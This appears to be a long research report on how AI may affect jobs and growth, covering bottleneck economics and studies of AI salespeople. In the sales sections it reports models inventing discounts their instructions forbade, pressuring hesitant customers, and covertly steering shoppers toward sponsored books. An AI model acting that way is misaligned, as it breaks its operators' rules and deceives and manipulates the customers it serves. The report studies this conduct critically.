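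If a human driver ignores a road closure, that driver may lose their licence. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them, and a regulator has good reason to stop the whole fleet. Shared software also makes recovery faster, because one correction fixes every car. AI is therefore likely to replace drivers unevenly, with periods of fast growth interrupted by sudden stops, even when it is safer on average.

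### How much would carry over to a superintelligence?

None of the AI systems in these studies could do everything that workers in these jobs do. The studies are therefore more useful for estimating how quickly employers, customers and regulators react to AI than for predicting how many jobs would survive a superintelligence.

Much of the unreliability would disappear as AI improved. Raising an agent's chance of success on each task from 70% to 99% raises its consistency from 0.16 to 0.96, at which point most companies could stop checking its routine answers. Translators who correct machine drafts could lose that work if the drafts no longer needed correcting. Regulators would still want to see a track record first.

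The way employers have adjusted so far also suggests how a faster change might begin. Suppose a fifth of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them. About half of the original staff remain after three years, and about a tenth after ten. So a company could nearly empty a department within a decade without laying anyone off, and a superintelligence that did the work better for less money would give the company a reason to move faster.

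## Can a few tasks that AI does not do hold back the rest?

Many economists expect AI to change the economy slowly even if firms adopt it eagerly. Most products depend on a series of tasks, so a task that hasn't become faster or cheaper can limit the gains from improving all the others. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists aren't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones published the article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, shortly after taking leave to work for Anthropic.

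### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, take up more of it. Wages are part of the reason. If factory workers produce twice as much and earn twice as much, a salon has to pay its hairdressers more, or they will leave for factory jobs. Pay therefore rises even in jobs with no productivity gains, as Rinehart (2024) notes in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*. A haircut takes as long as before, so its price rises relative to that of manufactured goods.

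Demand also matters. When food became cheap, people ate somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the fall in price, so farming's share of spending fell.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds the same pattern in computing. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. If AI made legal research or advertising copy almost free, their share of income would probably shrink too, and a growing share would go to whatever AI still couldn't do.

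### A formula that supports both sides

A simple formula shows how much the remaining tasks matter. Suppose production needs many equally important tasks, and call the output of each one *x*. Every *x* starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is one half, total output is

Y = 1 / (average of 1/x over all tasks)

Jones uses a version with two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard. If a machine does unlimited amounts of the easy task, 1/*x* for that task falls to zero. The average across both tasks falls from 1 to one half, so output doubles. Output can't rise further until more of the hard task gets done.

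If a share *s* of all tasks stays at the old level and the rest rise without limit, the average of 1/*x* approaches *s*, so output approaches 1/*s*. That is a tenfold rise if *s* is a tenth, and a hundredfold rise if *s* is a hundredth.

This assumes that people who did the other tasks now do nothing useful. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/*s* times as many workers and produces 1/*s* times as much, so its 1/*x* is *s*. The average of 1/*x* over all tasks is then *s* × *s*, so total output rises to 1/*s*².

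| Tasks AI makes free | Tasks left to people (*s*) | Output if displaced workers stay idle (1/*s*) | Output if they all move (1/*s*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | None | No limit | No limit |

Both sceptics and people who expect explosive growth can find support in the table. Automating a tenth of all tasks adds little more than a tenth to output, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by another ten, or by a hundred if workers move. Both sides should therefore expect modest gains from AI so far, and those gains are weak evidence about what would happen near full automation.

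The Baumol effect also follows from the formula. Suppose a tenth of tasks stay at a productivity of 1 and AI makes the others ten times as productive. Output rises from 1 to about 5.3. A group of tasks' share of spending is its share of all tasks multiplied by Y/*x*, so the slow tasks go from 10% of spending to 53%. If the other tasks become a hundred times as productive, output reaches 9.2 and the slow tasks account for 92% of spending. A further tenfold improvement in the fast tasks would raise output by only 8%.

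In the last column of the table, everyone can still have a job, but nearly everyone has had to change what they do. With 99% of tasks automated, the whole workforce does work that used to occupy one person in a hundred. The telephone operators' experience suggests that many people wouldn't make that change successfully, so the real gain would probably lie between the two columns.

### How much the elasticity matters

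For any elasticity σ below 1, output rises to (1/*s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) times its old level if displaced workers stay idle, and to (1/*s*) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ) times that level if they move. If AI does all but a tenth of tasks (*s* = 0.1), an elasticity of one half, chosen for easy arithmetic, limits output to ten times its old level if the workers stay idle and a hundred times if they move. At an elasticity of 0.3, those limits fall to 2.7 times and 27 times.

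Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, where a lower number means that one task is harder to replace with another. Most estimates of the elasticity between machines and labour across the economy fall between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates already include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between a fixed set of tasks must be harder. The falling income share of computers also suggests that the elasticity between tasks is below 1. If it were 1 or more, making a single task free would be enough to make output unlimited, which decades of nearly free computing have not done.

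The gains in their examples are small. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of one half, and by less at 0.3. In another example, AI does half of all paid work, their rough estimate of the share that is cognitive. That work accounts for a third of the economy, and output would rise by only 18% if it became infinitely productive.

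Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a similar example from Jones's article, in which replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, raises output by 19%. That result requires an elasticity of about 0.2, whereas an elasticity of 0.5 would double output.

In both examples, the displaced workers stay idle and the AI invents nothing useful for the rest of the economy. The examples fairly estimate what cheap cognitive work would add by itself, but a superintelligence would also design robots, and the displaced office workers would look for other jobs.

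### How long would the last tasks take?

The speed of the change depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that automation can continue indefinitely without growth speeding up. In one of its examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth is steady. People do a smaller and smaller share of the tasks, but those tasks are essential and expensive, so workers still receive about two thirds of income. This could explain why American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

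Jones and Tonetti tried to measure automation by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

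Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their results are sensitive to it. They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, that estimate would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income cannot be infinite, so that date only marks where the model stops being usable. In a May 2026 talk, Jones showed faster versions of both paths, with growth reaching 13% on the computer-industry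 path.

On the historical path, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever. Growth statistics could therefore give very little warning of which future was coming.

The late dates come largely from the assumed rate of automation. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take about 170 years to fall from 19% to 1%. At 4%, roughly the computer industry's rate, it would take about 70. The rate rises over time in the simulations, so the share falls sooner. But to bring it down to 1% in ten years, a superintelligence would have to take over a quarter of the remaining tasks each year, far faster than anything in the historical data. People who think superintelligence is near have no reason to accept dates based on that history, and the simulations can't test whether they are right about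 that.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly criticizes the Jones and Tonetti model for including nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. These are good reasons to expect bottlenecks to ease sooner than in the model, though Coey doesn't calculate how much sooner.

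### What it would take to stop explosive growth

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, reviewed the arguments about explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical rate. They weighed nine objections, including bottlenecks, and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They thought bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth only if the parameters in economic models had implausible values. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical limits.

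The task formula can be used to calculate what share of today's tasks AI would have to leave to people to keep output from ever rising more than tenfold. If displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, that share is 32% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 20% at 0.3, and 10% if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Even with a tenfold limit, the economy could grow explosively, at 30% a year, for almost nine years.

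An estimate that AI can't do 20% or 30% of tasks is modest for today's AI but very high for a superintelligence, at least for cognitive work. A superintelligence by definition outperforms people at practically all such work. Shulman argues that an AI could learn marketing as people do, in reply to economists who say that a company would still need it. His argument applies to any other bottleneck that consists of skill.

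Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades: helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A superintelligence would negotiate better than any person, and with good enough robots it could do the wiring. Whether it would take over the other three depends partly on whether people want a human to do them.

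Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further and predicts that AI will beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blog post argues that the elasticity then stops mattering for human labour, because the remaining weak links are things like energy. The reasoning is sound, but the date depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. There are unlikely to be enough of them by then to do the world's manual work, because few humanoid robots exist and factories take a long time to build.

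### Checking by people

People might still have to check what AI has done. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the need for checking will limit growth once intelligence is abundant. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verification takes human time and experience, which are much harder to expand. They point out that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge these in seconds. Judging a company's five-year plan takes much longer.

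The supply of people who can check AI's work well could also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that gives its beginners' work to AI trains fewer people who could later spot the AI's mistakes. The fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI would make this worse if it lasted. Experts also help AI replace them when they turn what they know into training data.

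Checking AI work could keep many people employed. Suppose a person has to check every piece of it, and checking takes a tenth as long as it would take a person to do the work. Today's workforce, if it did nothing but check, could then handle ten times today's output. Everyone would have a job as long as customers wanted that much.

But Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI without checking its work, because the firm keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk. If so, a shortage of checkers would make the work worse, but it wouldn't stop AI from taking it over. The shortage would mainly hold back firms that have to pay for their mistakes, such as airlines and hospitals.

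Firms could also use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that current systems have this problem. A superintelligence would check work far better than any person, so the only reason to keep human checkers would be distrust of the AI. That could be an excellent reason, since nobody could easily tell whether a system that skilled was hiding something. It would be a weaker reason for work whose results simpler tools can confirm, such as a mathematical proof written for proof-checking software.

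Sales is somewhere in between. A company can count an AI seller's revenue every day, but it may learn only months later that the AI promised customers something the product can't do.

### Time, land and the law

Even if people trusted the AI completely, clinical trials and other physical processes would still take time. The waiting would create very few jobs, and it would mostly delay output without capping it. If a crystal takes a week to grow, for example, a factory can grow a thousand at once.

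Land is a firmer limit. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Suppose these make up 5% of costs, their supply can't increase, and everything else becomes free. Displaced workers can't make more land, so the smaller of the two gains applies. Output could rise twentyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 3.6-fold at 0.3. Scarce land could slow growth a great deal, but it wouldn't protect jobs, because the extra income would go to landowners and an economy could be short of land and energy while employing no one.

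Legal authority keeps people in work, since a court can require a human judge however good the software is. But a judge may need much less time for each decision. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person does each task alone, while Coey suggests that people and machines will share many bottleneck tasks. If AI preparation cut a judge's work on a case from ten hours to one, the same judges could decide ten times as many cases. The courts would then need fewer judges unless the number of cases rose just as much.

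The same could happen in sales. If the law required a person to approve every contract, an AI could still find the customer, negotiate the terms and write a one-page summary for the person who signs. An employee who spent five minutes on each contract could approve nearly a hundred in an eight-hour day.

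## How well can AI sell?

In a large 2026 trial, an AI that sold through website chat did about as well as human staff, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. The head of the company that makes the AI ran the trial. Few salespeople work mainly through website chat, and the main experiments don't cover large contracts or relationships that last for years.

### Who works in sales

American employers had 13.4 million people in sales jobs in May 2025, about one employee in twelve, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The count leaves out the self-employed.

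| Occupation | US jobs, May 2025 | Usual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 3.90 million | Shoppers |
| Cashiers | 3.09 million | Shoppers |
| Rental clerks and parts salespeople | 0.67 million | Shoppers and tradespeople |
| Wholesale and manufacturing representatives | 1.52 million | Businesses |
| General services representatives | 1.26 million | Businesses and households |
| Insurance and financial sales agents | 0.97 million | Households and businesses |
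| Supervisors | 1.34 million | Mostly shoppers |
| All others, including estate agents | 0.68 million | Mixed |

More than half of these people serve customers in shops. They also fetch goods, restock shelves and take payment, so an AI that is good at conversation can't replace them without robots, self-checkouts or customers who buy online. The two groups of representatives, who do much of the selling to businesses, hold about a fifth of the jobs.

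People who sell by telephone are harder to count because many have other job titles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recognizing sales workers on Salesperson Day* (2025) lists only 66,430 telemarketers in May 2024. Another Bureau series gave 167,700 for 2018 and projected a 16.6% fall over ten years. Even allowing for differences between the two counts, the occupation shrank much faster than projected. AI that could hold a sales conversation arrived late in the period, so a more likely cause than AI is that people stopped answering calls from strangers.

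Recent figures for other sellers are mixed. The number of wholesale and manufacturing representatives who sell non-technical products fell by 2.3% in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported. The number of sales engineers, who explain technical products to business buyers, had fallen by 13.2% since May 2022. But the bureau's figures imply that the number of general services representatives rose by 5.6% in the year to May 2025. Each estimate pools three years of surveys, so changes over a single year are weak evidence. A separate household survey, in FRED's *Employment Level* (2026), counted between 13.9 and 14.4 million sales workers in every month from December 2025 to April 2026, with no clear trend.

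The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that sales employment will fall by 1.4% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of online shopping and AI tools. That forecast assumes technology improves at its historical pace. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, so the small projected decline is not evidence against a superintelligence quickly taking over sales jobs.

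A complete sale can involve six tasks: finding a buyer, learning what the buyer needs, answering objections, negotiating terms, closing (getting the buyer to commit) and taking responsibility afterwards for what was promised. A cashier does very little of this, while someone who manages a supplier's largest customers may do all six for years. Most experiments on AI sellers test how well they learn what the buyer needs, answer objections and close.

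### Early experiments with real customers

The best-known early experiment predates modern chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*) received a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a person, chosen at random. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

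When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended the call sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its skill was the same. Greater skill alone might not overcome that prejudice. But the loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now than in 2019.

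Fang, Yuan and colleagues (*Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, 2025) tested a more modern chatbot on a large international shopping platform in September and October 2023. Of 44,614 shoppers who had a question before buying, two thirds got the chatbot and the rest got an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%.

The gain came mainly from more people buying, and the researchers found no rise in returns or fall in customer ratings. In their other tests on the platform, better AI translation of searches and AI-written product descriptions raised sales by only about 2% to 3%. This suggests the chatbot did well partly because there was no existing service for it to replace.

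Shoppers in the chatbot experiment spent $1.86 each on average, so a 16.3% increase comes to roughly 27 cents per shopper. The platform had decided that answering shoppers' questions before a sale wasn't worth an employee's time, and kept its staff for problems after a sale. Because no employee had been doing the chatbot's job, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot would have sold as well as a person.

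AI did worse in live video. UBC's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* describes a study of 328 products from a fashion retailer on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Human presenters promoted 74 of the products in livestreams, AI presenters promoted 72, and the other 182 had no presenter. The human presenters raised sales significantly. The AI presenters did barely better than none, and the study's abstract, which appears in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper* (2025), describes their effect as not significant. The study didn't assign products at random, so differences between the products may explain some of the gap.

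The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with an online grocer to find out what the AI presenters lacked. Letting them answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25%, and it was the only change that brought them level with human presenters. More realistic voices and faces helped less. Language models now answer questions well, so the poor first result is weak evidence about current systems.

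### Tests with simulated customers

Researchers can test many AI sellers cheaply by having another AI play the customer. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, using 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English that involved selling financial services and consumer goods. The test, SalesLLM, scores sellers out of ten. Half the score depends on how willing to buy the customer seems at the end, and half on how well the seller learned the customer's needs, answered objections, won a commitment and agreed on a next step.

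Su and colleagues had human salespeople and 15 AI models sell to a customer played by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In Chinese, the humans, who had at least a year's experience, averaged 6.33. Five of the AI models scored higher, and the best two scored 6.74. Su and colleagues conclude that the best models match junior to intermediate salespeople in Chinese. They didn't test expert salespeople, or any human salespeople in English.

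The results depend heavily on the simulated customer. Su and colleagues trained their own on more than 8,000 sales conversations, and it resisted for longer than GPT-4o did. With this customer in place of GPT-4o, a small model called GLM-4-9B rose from eighth place to first in Chinese. In English, models' scores with the two customers had a correlation of only 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The human sellers faced only the more easily persuaded GPT-4o customer, so the comparison with people is less certain than it appears from the scores.

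Another test, *SmartSalesBench* (Teja and Reddy, 2026), uses 12 kinds of simulated buyer meant to resist a phone seller. In a comparison of four models over 13,680 sessions, the most successful was Phi3.5-mini, a very small model, which made a sale 70.7% of the time. Few real sellers could match that rate, so the simulated buyers are probably too easy to persuade.

Su and colleagues also let models approach a customer again after a refusal. When one customer asked for time to think, the model responded with a limited-time discount, claims about the product's popularity and warnings that stock was running out. The customer then refused outright. A good salesperson would probably have waited. When GPT-4o played the customer, it stayed polite under the same kind of pressure, which hid the harm of pushing too hard.

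Some models invented discounts to win the sale, even though their instructions forbade it. An employer would have to honour the discount or disappoint a customer, so a high score on this test can overstate how useful the model is.

### The trial on 100 websites

In the largest experiment so far, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo with real customers on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Sixty of the sites were online shops, 25 sold travel, and 15 sold services such as language courses and home repairs. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no sales agent, Javo, or GPT-5.2, a leading general-purpose model when the trial began. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's usual human chat staff instead.

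Javo is a fairly small open model further trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Both AI agents used the same chat window and product information, and both opened by saying they were AI. California has a law on disclosing bots, and similar European Union rules took effect in August 2026, so many sellers are no longer allowed to hide that their agents are AI.

Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a plausible range of 5.1% to 14.9%. That average includes the 92% of visitors who never used the chat. Among people who did use it, Javo sold to 11.26% and the human staff sold to 11.20%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Customers rated them almost equally, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of five.

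The human staff cost $3.40 per conversation and Javo cost 6 cents, or 1.8% as much. Each sale cost about $30 with the staff and 53 cents with Javo. The 6 cents covers computing and monitoring but not any profit for Javo's maker, so a website owner would save somewhat less. Even at ten times the price, Javo would cost less than a fifth as much as the staff.

| | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
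| Asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |
| Cost per conversation | $0.06 | $0.14 | $3.40 |

Tannenbaum is the chief executive of the company behind Javo, and he reports no independent statistical review or registration of the trial. The plan counted Javo as equal to the human staff if it sold no more than 10% less than they did, but the results give this limit as 7%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the plausible range only went down to 5% less.

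Visitors who got Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue than visitors who got GPT-5.2, but only 10.0% more than visitors with no agent. If both figures are right, adding GPT-5.2 lowered revenue by about 6%. That is a strangely large loss for a chat window that most visitors ignored, even though a clumsy agent could put some customers off. Until someone independent repeats the trial, the exact gains deserve less trust than the broad finding that a cheap AI can do this job.

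The comparison with people also has limits. The 59 human workers were ordinary chat staff, half with about two years or less in the job. Visitors knew before typing whether they would be chatting with a person or an AI, so the two may have drawn different kinds of customers. On the English SalesLLM test, however, Javo also did well against more experienced sellers, scoring 7.01 compared with 6.88 for those with at least five years' experience and 6.13 for those with one to three.

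Javo's success doesn't contradict the 2019 result, since a person who opens a chat window to ask about a sofa is in a different mood from someone who answers an unexpected sales call. In the trial, Javo always disclosed that it was an AI, so the results can't show how many sales it lost by doing so. But it still matched human staff, which is good evidence that disclosure needn't ruin routine online sales.

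GPT-5.2 asked fewer questions than Javo and resolved fewer objections, although it is a much stronger model overall, possibly because developers train general assistants to inform people rather than close sales. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), Tannenbaum looked at 279 requests that seemed to be about buying something. None of the first replies used any of the phrases he had listed for a concrete next step, such as starting a trial. He then tried five invented scenarios with a small model. When told to act as a salesperson, it proposed a next step in all five instead of two, but it still chose the right product in only three. Five cases are too few to measure anything, and general models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.2.

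### AI can change which product people choose

An AI can sell more without serving the customer well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far an AI could steer shoppers without their noticing. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue, in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

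| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Placed them high in search results | 22.4% |
| AI showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| AI tried to persuade people to pick them | 61.2% |
| AI persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI persuaded and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given 20%, so persuasion in conversation made a large difference, while a good position in the list made little. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the AI tried to persuade them openly, and under 15% did when it hid its intentions.

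Persuasion changed which book people picked, but it didn't make them value the book more. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

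The experiment had no human seller, so it can't show that AI persuades better than a person would. People also have less reason to compare alternatives or ask a friend when choosing a free e-book than when choosing a pension or a car. Still, the sellers were ordinary general-purpose models with a few instructions, and all five had similar effects. This makes it hard to argue that today's AI lacks the basic ability to persuade.

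### Large contracts and long relationships

These experiments left out much of what highly paid salespeople do. None of them tested bargaining. Fang and colleagues kept prices the same for everyone, for example, and Tannenbaum's agents could make only offers the website had approved in advance. The AI also didn't have to find customers, because they had already come to the shop or website or were on a list to call.

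Three of the 100 websites sold logistics services to businesses. For those sites, the trial counted only qualified leads, meaning enquiries good enough for the company to follow up. Good leads are useful, but someone still has to turn them into contracts. The trial also measured only five months of sales, which is too short to show whether customers came back year after year.

Selling to a large company usually means convincing several people. Amodei says that lawyers, security staff and several levels of managers are involved when a large company buys Claude Code. Suppose five people all have to agree, and a good seller has an 80% chance of convincing each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a deal is only 33%. A seller with a 95% chance of convincing each person would win 77% of deals. Selling skill could therefore matter more with a committee than with a single shopper.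 But committees also reject products for reasons no pitch can change, such as a spent budget or an upcoming merger.

Selling also takes the administrative skill to keep track of many contacts and stages. Tannenbaum cites tests from 2025 in which leading AI agents completed fewer than 58% of customer-management tasks that took one exchange, and about 35% of those that took several. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

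A study of a Chinese matchmaking service comes closer to the kind of sale that depends on trust. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) examined conversations with parents seeking partners for their adult children. The service cost up to 1,688 yuan a year, and parents had to discuss intimate family matters before they would buy. The AI tried to close the sale in 72% of its conversations, but the customer's trust never reached the level the researchers considered necessary.

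Chen and colleagues also compared 60 conversations held by human staff, 25 of which led to a sale. The successful sellers were better at drawing out what a parent wanted and at judging when to press ahead or wait. Remembering earlier details made no detectable difference, which suggests that an AI whose main advantage is memory would gain little from it in sales.

This is more a warning about pushy AI than proof that people sell better. The human conversations in the first comparison were chosen from completed sales, which made people look unusually good. Across the whole platform, human staff made a sale in only about one conversation in 200, so a small sample would contain few sales whether a person or an AI did the selling.

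On Metaculus' *Services Sales Representatives*, the forecaster Adonis da Silva expects AI to have less effect on sales roles that deal with businesses or expensive items. That is plausible, but the fall in the number of sales engineers shows that an occupation that sells complicated products to businesses can shrink even when AI isn't the cause.

Cost helps explain why employers might be cautious. Representatives who sell technical and scientific products to businesses earn an average of about $120,000 a year. Suppose one of them wins ten contracts worth $1 million each, so her pay is 1.2% of her sales. If a free AI took her place and won nine, the company would save $120,000 but lose $1 million in revenue. It would be worse off if its profit on a contract was above 12%. An employer can gain by replacing website chat staff even if the AI sells slightly less, but for large contracts the AI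 has to be at least as good as the person it replaces, and the employer has to be confident of that in advance.

### What would a superintelligent seller add?

A superintelligent seller could study everything public about a customer, prepare for each objection and notice when to stop talking. It would also be less likely to push too hard, which the models did with simulated customers and anxious parents. Most weaknesses of current AI sellers come from a lack of skill, so a superintelligence wouldn't share them.

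An AI could have an advantage in long relationships. Salespeople change jobs, and each replacement has to get to know the customer from the start. An AI could stay on the account for decades and remember every conversation. Contracts usually bind the company rather than the salesperson. A new AI seller would still lack a track record at first, though its employer could partly make up for that with refunds or guarantees.

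How much more it would sell is less certain, because **buyers have limited money**. A family that needs one sofa will usually buy only one. A brilliant seller can affect which sofa they choose, much as the AI in the book experiment affected which book people picked. But if every furniture shop had an equally brilliant seller, their efforts would largely cancel out. Fang and colleagues similarly warn that competition could offset retailers' gains once the whole industry uses AI.

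**Attention is limited too.** Suppose a purchasing manager receives 40 sales emails a week and reads 20 of them. If AI makes such emails almost free and she receives 4,000 but still reads 20, the chance that she reads any particular one falls from one in two to one in 200. Even a perfect email can't persuade her if she doesn't open it. Telemarketing may already have suffered from this problem. If email does too, personal introductions could become more valuable, which would favour salespeople with many good contacts.

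**Buyers can use AI as well.** Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research products, and that about 23% made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. A buyer's AI could read the whole contract, check the seller's claims and compare every competing offer without tiring or being swayed by flattery. If it were as capable as the seller's AI, it could undo much of the advantage of superhuman persuasion.

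That protection depends on whether the buyer's AI works for the buyer. In the book experiment, the AI that seemed to be helping people choose was secretly working for the sponsor. A shopper using a free assistant funded by advertisers might be in the same position. Large companies could afford an independent adviser, so superhuman persuasion is more dangerous to ordinary consumers than to professional buyers.

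AI buyers would make selling harder for humans. An AI purchasing agent could ask 200 suppliers for a price and negotiate with all of them within an hour, so a sales representative who needed a day to reply would miss the deal. Sellers also gain less from personal rapport as AI does more of the buying.

**Harmful persuasion would also provoke a reaction.** People who feel cheated return goods, warn others and complain to regulators. Labels barely reduced the AI's influence in the book experiment, so a government that wanted to protect consumers might have to ban some kinds of persuasion instead of just requiring a label. Companies would also have reasons to restrain their own AI. In Tannenbaum's trial, a filter checked the agents' prices and discounts, but an agent still had to be paused on two sites after a check for unauthorised discounts was triggered.

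All four limits reduce how much a superintelligent seller could achieve, but none is a strong reason to employ a person. If even perfect skill adds little to sales, a human and a superintelligence might sell nearly the same amount, and the employer would choose the cheaper one. This has apparently already happened in website chat, where Javo and the human staff sold equally well and differed only in cost. A rule against manipulation would apply to AI sellers without requiring anyone to hire a human.

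### Which sales jobs look easiest to take over?

Jobs selling standard products by chat or telephone are the easiest for AI to take over. The conversations are short, the product information is already on a computer, and a mistake usually costs no more than a refund. AI has already matched ordinary staff at selling by chat. Its success at calling strangers is less certain, because telling customers that the caller was an AI greatly reduced sales in a 2019 study, but few people still work mainly as telemarketers.

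Representatives who sell ordinary supplies or software to small businesses come next. They also do much of their work by phone and email, and one buyer can often decide alone. Insurance and financial agents do similar work but usually need a licence. In the 2026 trial, the AI on financial advice sites was allowed to book a meeting but not to recommend an investment. Rules like that could keep a person in the job even after AI had taken over most of the preparation.

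Shop assistants and cashiers are harder to replace directly because much of their work is physical. A superintelligence could answer customers' questions through a phone or a screen on the first day, but someone would still have to find the right shoe size and tidy the shelves. Their jobs depend more on robots and on how many people keep visiting shops than on how well AI can sell. Since they make up more than half of all sales workers, most people in sales could still have jobs even if AI surpassed every human at persuasion.

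Salespeople who manage large customers and negotiate complicated contracts are the hardest to replace. Losing one customer can cost more than a salesperson's annual pay, several people have to agree to each deal, and buyers may want someone they have known for years. An employer would want strong evidence that an AI can do this work before giving it such an account, but could collect that evidence only slowly because each salesperson closes few deals.

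Even these jobs could become much scarcer without disappearing. Suppose meetings with customers take up a quarter of an account manager's week, and AI takes over the research, proposals and follow-up that fill the rest. Each manager could then look after four times as many customers. Every large customer could still have a person to call, but the supplier would need only a quarter as many account managers unless it found more customers.

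## Will people insist on dealing with people?

Some buyers will ask for a human salesperson even if an AI sells better. They may doubt that the AI is competent, want someone they can hold responsible, or value a person's involvement for its own sake. A better AI would resolve the doubts about competence but couldn't provide a person's involvement.

### Three reasons for wanting a person

Doubts about AI's competence should fade as it builds up a record and people get used to it. A patient who wants a human surgeon because robots make mistakes has no reason to insist once robots make fewer than human surgeons do. Such doubts can persist for a while after AI has become competent, as they did in the 2019 sales calls.

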